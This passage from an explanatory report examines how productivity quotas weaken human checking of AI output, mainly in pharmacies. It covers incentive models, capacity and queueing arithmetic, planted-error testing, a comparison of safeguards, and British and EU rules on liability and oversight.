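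These calculations show that weaker checking doesn't have to leave patients worse off than before, but they do little to justify quotas. In the prescription example, 1.2 errors per 1,000 get through after the AI arrives. That is safer than before, but only 0.3 would get through if the pharmacist still missed 10%, so hurried checking loses part of the AI's benefit.

### When better AI leads to worse results

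The miss rate may also rise because the AI has improved. If an employer pays a bonus for every correct item and the AI is nearly always right, the checker earns almost the whole bonus by approving everything. Careful work earns extra only on the rare items with an error. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call this the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin and colleagues prove that with this kind of simple bonus, the payment needed to keep people checking grows at least in inverse proportion to the AI's error rate. If errors become ten times rarer, the minimum payment in their formula becomes ten times larger. More complicated schemes can slow this growth, but none that depends only on accuracy can stop it.

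Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, reach a related conclusion about jobs in general. In their model, AI makes satisfactory work especially easy to produce, so employers have to pay more to motivate high effort.

A simple case shows how this could affect errors. Yin and colleagues illustrate their model by assuming that the chance of catching an error equals the checker's effort, and that the cost of effort rises with its square. With a fixed bonus for each correct item, the share of errors caught is then proportional to the AI's error rate. If the bonus is just large enough for the checker to catch 80% of errors when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the results are:

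| AI's error rate | Errors caught | Items wrong after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 2.5% | 40% | 1.5% |
| 1.25% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 0.46% |

Halving the AI's error rate from 5% to 2.5% makes the final output worse. The error rate has to fall to 1.25% before the output is as good as it was at the start. Further improvements help, although hardly anyone is still checking by then.

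Real professionals would probably not respond this strongly, because the checkers in the model know exactly how often the AI is wrong and care only about pay and effort. But the calculation suggests that the most dangerous period may come when the AI is good enough that people relax but still makes many errors. Paying people for catching planted errors avoids the problem in the model, because the employer decides how often those errors appear.

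The number of errors is also an incomplete measure of harm. If an AI system eliminates spelling mistakes but occasionally confuses two drugs, patients could be harmed more even though the number of errors falls. Volume also matters when AI helps people produce more work. The software company's programmers eventually submitted 3.1 times as many changes, so the share with an undetected defect would have to fall by about two-thirds to keep the number of such changes the same. A pharmacy is less exposed to this problem because faster software doesn't make doctors write more prescriptions.

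## What an organisation needs before it relies on a human check

Better AI can make up for weaker checking, but an employer can't tell whether it has done so without knowing how much time reviewers have and what share of errors they miss. An insurer or a regulator could ask for both figures before accepting a human check as a safeguard.

### Enough time for every item

Reviewers have enough time if the number of items, multiplied by the time each one needs, is no more than the reviewing time available. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes this as

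V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of outputs to review in a given period, L is the time each one needs and C is the reviewers' total time.

Suppose a pharmacy expects one pharmacist to check 400 prescriptions a day, and a proper check takes 90 seconds. Checking them all properly would take 10 hours. If the pharmacist has 7 hours for checking, they can properly check 280 prescriptions, or 70%.

If every prescription needs an approval before it can leave the shop, the computer will record 400 approvals whether the pharmacist spent 63 seconds on each prescription or checked 280 properly and approved 120 unread, so the records won't show that three hours of checking are missing. On the invented curve in the previous section, where 5% of items contain an error before review, the full ten hours of checking would let through 2.2 errors a day. Spreading seven hours evenly would let through 2.8, and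 leaving 120 prescriptions unread would let through 7.5. An even shortfall may therefore do little harm, but only if the shorter check still includes every important step. A pharmacist who is short of time may, for example, stop opening the patient's record.

*Guidance for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Community Pharmacy Practice* (2026), a study of pharmacists in Ontario, uses the term "human-on-the-loop" for people who approve AI output automatically because the system requires an approval. Any system meant to include real human review can end up working this way, depending on how the pharmacist responds to it.

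The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of the time per item. An employer should time people who carry out every required step, and confirm that they catch most errors at that pace. Timing only staff who already meet their targets, as CVS allegedly did, can produce a standard that is too short for the full check, because those staff may be skipping steps. The estimate should also be an average that includes difficult items. If 95% of prescriptions take 75 seconds and the other 5% take just over six minutes because the pharmacist has to phone a doctor, the average is 90 seconds. A manager who planned for 75 seconds each would allow 1 hour and 40 minutes too little for 400 prescriptions.

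Reviewers need some spare time because work arrives unevenly. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and an average review time of 90 seconds, items wait an average of 6 minutes if the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 28.5 minutes if the reviewer is busy 95% of the time. An employer who fills every minute of the day should therefore expect long queues, which push reviewers to shorten their checks.

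Hiring more reviewers may not solve the problem for long if anyone can submit work and AI makes submitting easier. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If the total load grows by a constant share g each year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the shortage by

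ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years

At 30% growth a year, that is only 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes limiting the load an office accepts for review, measured by features a computer can count, such as an application's pages and claims. The proposal is theoretical, and its simulation uses assumed growth rates. It is also less relevant to hospitals and pharmacies, where the number of patients limits the work and extra staff may be enough.

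### Planting errors and checking twice

People who have enough time to check may not use it well, so an employer also has to measure how many errors they miss. Airports do this with a technique called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a weapon or a bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then displays a message telling the screener that the threat was artificial. A pharmacy could put prescriptions for invented patients into the queue in the same way, and withdraw each one as soon as the pharmacist has decided on it.

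These tests become more important as AI makes fewer errors, because people tend to miss things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in artificial baggage images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, which may improve the checking it is meant to measure. If software makes 3 errors per 1,000 prescriptions, a pharmacist who checks 280 a day meets fewer than one real error a day. Adding two planted errors a day more than triples that number. The pharmacist will probably stay more alert, which is good for patients, but the measured miss rate then applies only while the employer keeps planting errors. An employer who tests staff for a month and then stops may underestimate the share of errors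 they miss afterwards.

A usable estimate takes more planted errors than most people would guess. The table gives the approximate number needed for a 95% margin of error of 10 or 5 percentage points either way:

| True miss rate | Planted errors for a margin of 10 points | Planted errors for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 138 |
| 25% | 72 | 288 |
| 40% | 92 | 369 |

If a pharmacist's true miss rate is 25%, an employer would need 72 planted errors to estimate it to within 10 percentage points, which would take 36 shifts at two per shift. A team of ten could reach 72 in four days, but the result would describe only the team's average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the miss rate from 10% to 25% after a new target is introduced, the employer would need about 100 planted errors before the change and 100 after it.

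The planted errors should resemble the AI's real mistakes, especially those it states confidently. Otherwise, the employer may learn only that staff can spot errors the software would have flagged anyway. Even realistic errors won't expose a reviewer who recognises bad output but approves it in ordinary work to meet a target for agreeing with the AI, like the one reported at naviHealth.

In a blind second review, another person checks a sample of items without knowing what the first reviewer decided. This can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant, but it takes a lot of work. If 2 in 1,000 approved prescriptions are wrong, rechecking 1,000 of them at 90 seconds each takes 25 hours and should turn up about two errors at most.

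If two people independently check the same items before anyone has corrected them, the employer can also estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reviewer finds 40 errors, the second finds 35, and 28 are on both lists. The first reviewer caught 28 of the second reviewer's 35, or 80%, so the first reviewer's 40 errors are probably about 80% of the total. That puts the total at about 50. Together they found 47, so both missed about 3.

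This estimate assumes that an error the first reviewer misses is no harder for the second reviewer to find. If both have read the same convincing AI draft, they may well miss the same errors, and the true total will be higher than 50. It is therefore better for the second reviewer to start from the original evidence without seeing the AI's answer, although this takes longer.

Staff can also game the tests. They may learn to recognise invented patients, warn colleagues, or query anything unusual so as not to miss a planted error. An employer has to keep changing the errors and count false alarms too. Reporting results by team removes some of the reason to cheat, but makes it harder to find a person who needs training. A planted error that escapes into the real workflow could also harm a patient, so the software has to reveal the test before anyone fills a bottle or phones a doctor about it.

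### Safeguards and what they cost

Once an employer knows that checking is too weak, it can choose among several remedies. The table applies five of them to the pharmacy with 400 prescriptions and 7 hours of checking time:

| Safeguard | Evidence that it reduces misses | Cost in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 280 prescriptions a day | Indirect but fairly strong: patent examiners with more time granted fewer doubtful patents | 3 more hours of pharmacist time, or 120 prescriptions left waiting | Managers may treat the cap as a target |
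| Full review of at least 15% of items | Weak: professional advice to smear laboratories, without a trial | 2¼ more hours than quick checks alone, if a quick check takes 45 seconds and a full one 3 minutes | Staff may pick easy items for full review |
| No individual speed scores | Indirect and mixed: people can neglect what nobody records, but monitoring has little effect on average | No extra staff unless people slow down | The workload stays the same |
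| Freedom to stop the line | No measured effect on misses | Ten pauses of 10 minutes use the time for 67 prescriptions | Staff may be afraid to use it |
| Only uncertain items go to people | Mixed: depends on whether the software flags its own errors | Saves staff time: 80 flagged items need 2 hours | Nobody checks the AI's confident errors |

There is stronger evidence for giving people more time than for any particular rule for doing so. American smear laboratories have had a workload cap for decades, but nobody had robust data to support the number regulators chose. An employer can set a better cap by measuring the miss rate at several speeds and setting the cap at the speed where misses start to rise. The cap should fall when the work gets harder, for instance if software takes over the easy prescriptions and leaves the pharmacist with the difficult ones.

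Removing individual speed scores has few drawbacks, so it is worth trying even if the evidence is mixed. To plan staffing, managers would still need to know how many items a team completes. They would lose an easy way to identify someone who is slow because of poor training, and would have to watch the work or talk to staff instead.

"Stopping the line" comes from factories where any worker who notices a fault may halt production. For a reviewer, it means being able to hold an item, or all the work, without a penalty. California's rule that a pharmacist may close an unsafely staffed pharmacy is a strong version. Closing delays the people waiting, some of whom may need their medicine urgently, so an employer needs a second pharmacist or another shop that can take over.

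Sending people only the uncertain items is the only safeguard that saves staff time. With 80 flagged prescriptions instead of 400, the pharmacist could spend more than five minutes on each. Checkers may also prefer it. Participants in the workshops run by Faas and colleagues were more positive about approaches such as making sure borderline answers got fair grades than about checking every answer.

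Checking only the items that the software flags can catch more errors than checking everything, if the software flags enough of them. Suppose a hurried pharmacist misses 25% of errors when checking everything, and an unhurried one misses 10% of the errors in flagged items. Checking only flagged items is then better if the software flags more than 83% of all errors. An employer can keep testing whether it does by having the pharmacist also check a random sample of the 320 unflagged items. Checking 20 a day would take half an hour, but if errors are rare, it would take months to find many.

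### Who carries the blame in Britain

When a pharmacist misses an error in a hurried check, the pharmacist's name is on the approval, but the employer set the pace and another company may have supplied the software. Professional bodies and regulators in Britain debated how to divide responsibility among the three during 2026.

The Pharmacists' Defence Association (PDA), a union that also arranges insurance for its members, published guidance in August based on what it calls a "Professional-in-the-Loop" approach. According to the PDA (2026), AI may influence decisions but can't take responsibility for them, so the pharmacist remains accountable. Chemist+Druggist reported in *PDA releases guidance on AI usage in pharmacies* that the guidance is a series of 15 documents. The first, *AI uses in healthcare* (2026), tells pharmacists to evaluate AI output critically before acting on it and to be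 able to justify each decision independently.

That document lists workflow management tools among uses with "lower direct clinical risk", though it warns that they can still influence decisions indirectly. The classification makes sense for software that orders stock, but it is too reassuring for software that sets how long a pharmacist has to check each prescription, because such software can weaken every check without changing any label.

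In October, Mark DasGupta, director of professional development at the Pharmacists' Defence Association (PDA), warned that pharmacists could become "liability sinks" while AI regulation is in its infancy (Bone, 2026, *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists’ Defence Association*). A liability sink is a person who takes the legal blame for harm that a system they don't control helped to cause. The term had already appeared in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, by Lawton, Morgan, Porter and seven colleagues (2024). The programme for DasGupta's talk at The Pharmacy Show described a "growing gap between professional responsibility and system control".

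The warning is in tension with the PDA's own guidance, which keeps pharmacists accountable. The two are compatible only if pharmacists also have enough control to justify that accountability, including the time to check and the freedom to refuse.

The General Pharmaceutical Council (GPhC), which regulates pharmacists in Great Britain, takes a similar view of personal responsibility. Its statement *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in pharmacy* (2026) holds pharmacists "personally accountable" for all decisions they make with AI and expects them to review its output for accuracy. Pharmacy owners must train staff, monitor AI tools and make sure the tools are safe. Inspectors will look for evidence that owners have done this. The GPhC does not regulate the tools.

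The statement gives no minimum time for a check, but it requires pharmacies to meet the GPhC's general standards, which date from 2018. Under those standards, a pharmacy must have enough staff, and its targets must not compromise patients' safety or the professional judgement of staff. Inspectors could therefore object to a harmful quota without any new law on AI, but they would have to show that it compromised safety or judgement. An employer's capacity calculation and miss rate would be good evidence either way. The GPhC's chief executive said in Pharmacy Business' *Pharmacists should use professional judgement while using AI* that the regulator plans further work on AI as it reviews its standards. That would be an opportunity to ask for those figures.

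Professional discipline is separate from paying compensation. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, expects patients to claim against the NHS organisation that treated them far more often than against the AI's developer. Its schemes cover NHS care that involves AI. A hospital pharmacist is therefore unlikely to pay damages personally, but could still face an investigation by the GPhC. Pharmacists in private shops usually depend on insurance that they or their employers buy.

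English courts will judge most of these claims by existing rules. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group that issues legal statements on new technology, concluded in July that English law needs no special liability regime for AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that the Bolam test still applies to clinicians, so they are generally not negligent if they acted in a way that a responsible body of their colleagues would accept. Hospital trusts also keep their own duty of care when they hand work to AI.

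A rushed reviewer may struggle to meet the Bolam test, because few responsible pharmacists would defend approving a prescription unread, even if they would have done the same in the same circumstances. NHS Resolution advises clinicians always to check AI results before making a clinical decision, and to record why they followed or overrode the AI. Such a record would help a pharmacist in court, but spending an extra 15 seconds on each of 400 prescriptions would add 1 hour and 40 minutes to the day.

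The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent group that advises the British medicines regulator (MHRA), has called for shared responsibility. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare Call for Evidence* (2026) summarises the 761 responses the Commission received. Respondents widely agreed that accountability should not rest with one person or institution. They disagreed about who should be liable when AI contributes to harm, with some choosing the professional, others the healthcare provider and others the manufacturer.

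The Commission's recommendations, published on September 10, would give each of these parties distinct responsibilities. Contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should set out who controls which risks, so that frontline staff are not "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. A contract could also state how long the manufacturer assumes a person will spend checking each output. If a pharmacy then allowed half that time, it would be much harder to blame only the pharmacist for a missed error.

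These are recommendations, and the government had not yet responded to them when the MHRA announced them in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Bone's *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says* (2026) reports that the Commission found professionals still need clarity about their responsibilities.

Reviewers should remain partly liable for the errors they miss, since fear of liability encourages careful checking. But it doesn't help a pharmacist who would need three more hours a day to check everything properly. The employer can provide that time, and it also receives the savings from a faster pace, so it should bear much of the liability when that pace leads to harm. English law already places liability on employers to some extent, because they are usually liable for their employees' negligence at work.

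### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, which mainly concerns system design, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override its output or stop it. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

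Many of the systems that professionals check are not high-risk under the Act. AI in medical devices often is, but tools for writing code or searching for earlier patents generally are not. An employer using those tools has no duty under Article 14 or 26 to have anyone oversee them.

The Act deals separately with software that monitors workers. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, to allocate tasks based on their behaviour or personal traits, or to decide on promotion and dismissal. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a system. But a simple timer that follows rules written entirely by people would probably not count as AI, so a queue like the one described in the CVS complaint could fall outside the Act.

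Under the Act's original text, these duties were to start on August 2, 2026 for uses on the Annex III list and on August 2, 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments that set the latest start dates at December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Employers should check the Act's current text before relying on the original dates.

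The Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, gives stronger protection to a narrower group. It covers digital labour platforms, such as apps that assign deliveries to couriers, and member states had until December 2, 2026 to write it into national law. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated decisions effectively. These staff must have the authority to override a decision, and platforms may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise mistreat them for doing their job. The directive would therefore protect a reviewer who restores a courier's wrongly suspended account from being disciplined for agreeing with the automated system too rarely, but it would not protect a pharmacist employed by an ordinary chain.

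The directive also bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making in ways that put undue pressure on platform workers or endanger their health. This rule could limit harmful quotas, but it covers only people who work through a platform, and it is meant to keep them safe rather than to make their checks accurate.

Neither law bans quotas for people who check AI output, limits how many items they may check, or sets a minimum time for each. Naito points out that oversight rules such as Article 14 presuppose that reviewers have the capacity to examine what they approve. A reviewer could argue that the "necessary support" in Article 26 includes enough time, but the same article leaves the employer free to organise its resources for oversight. Member states could set firmer limits, because the AI Act allows national laws that protect workers better.
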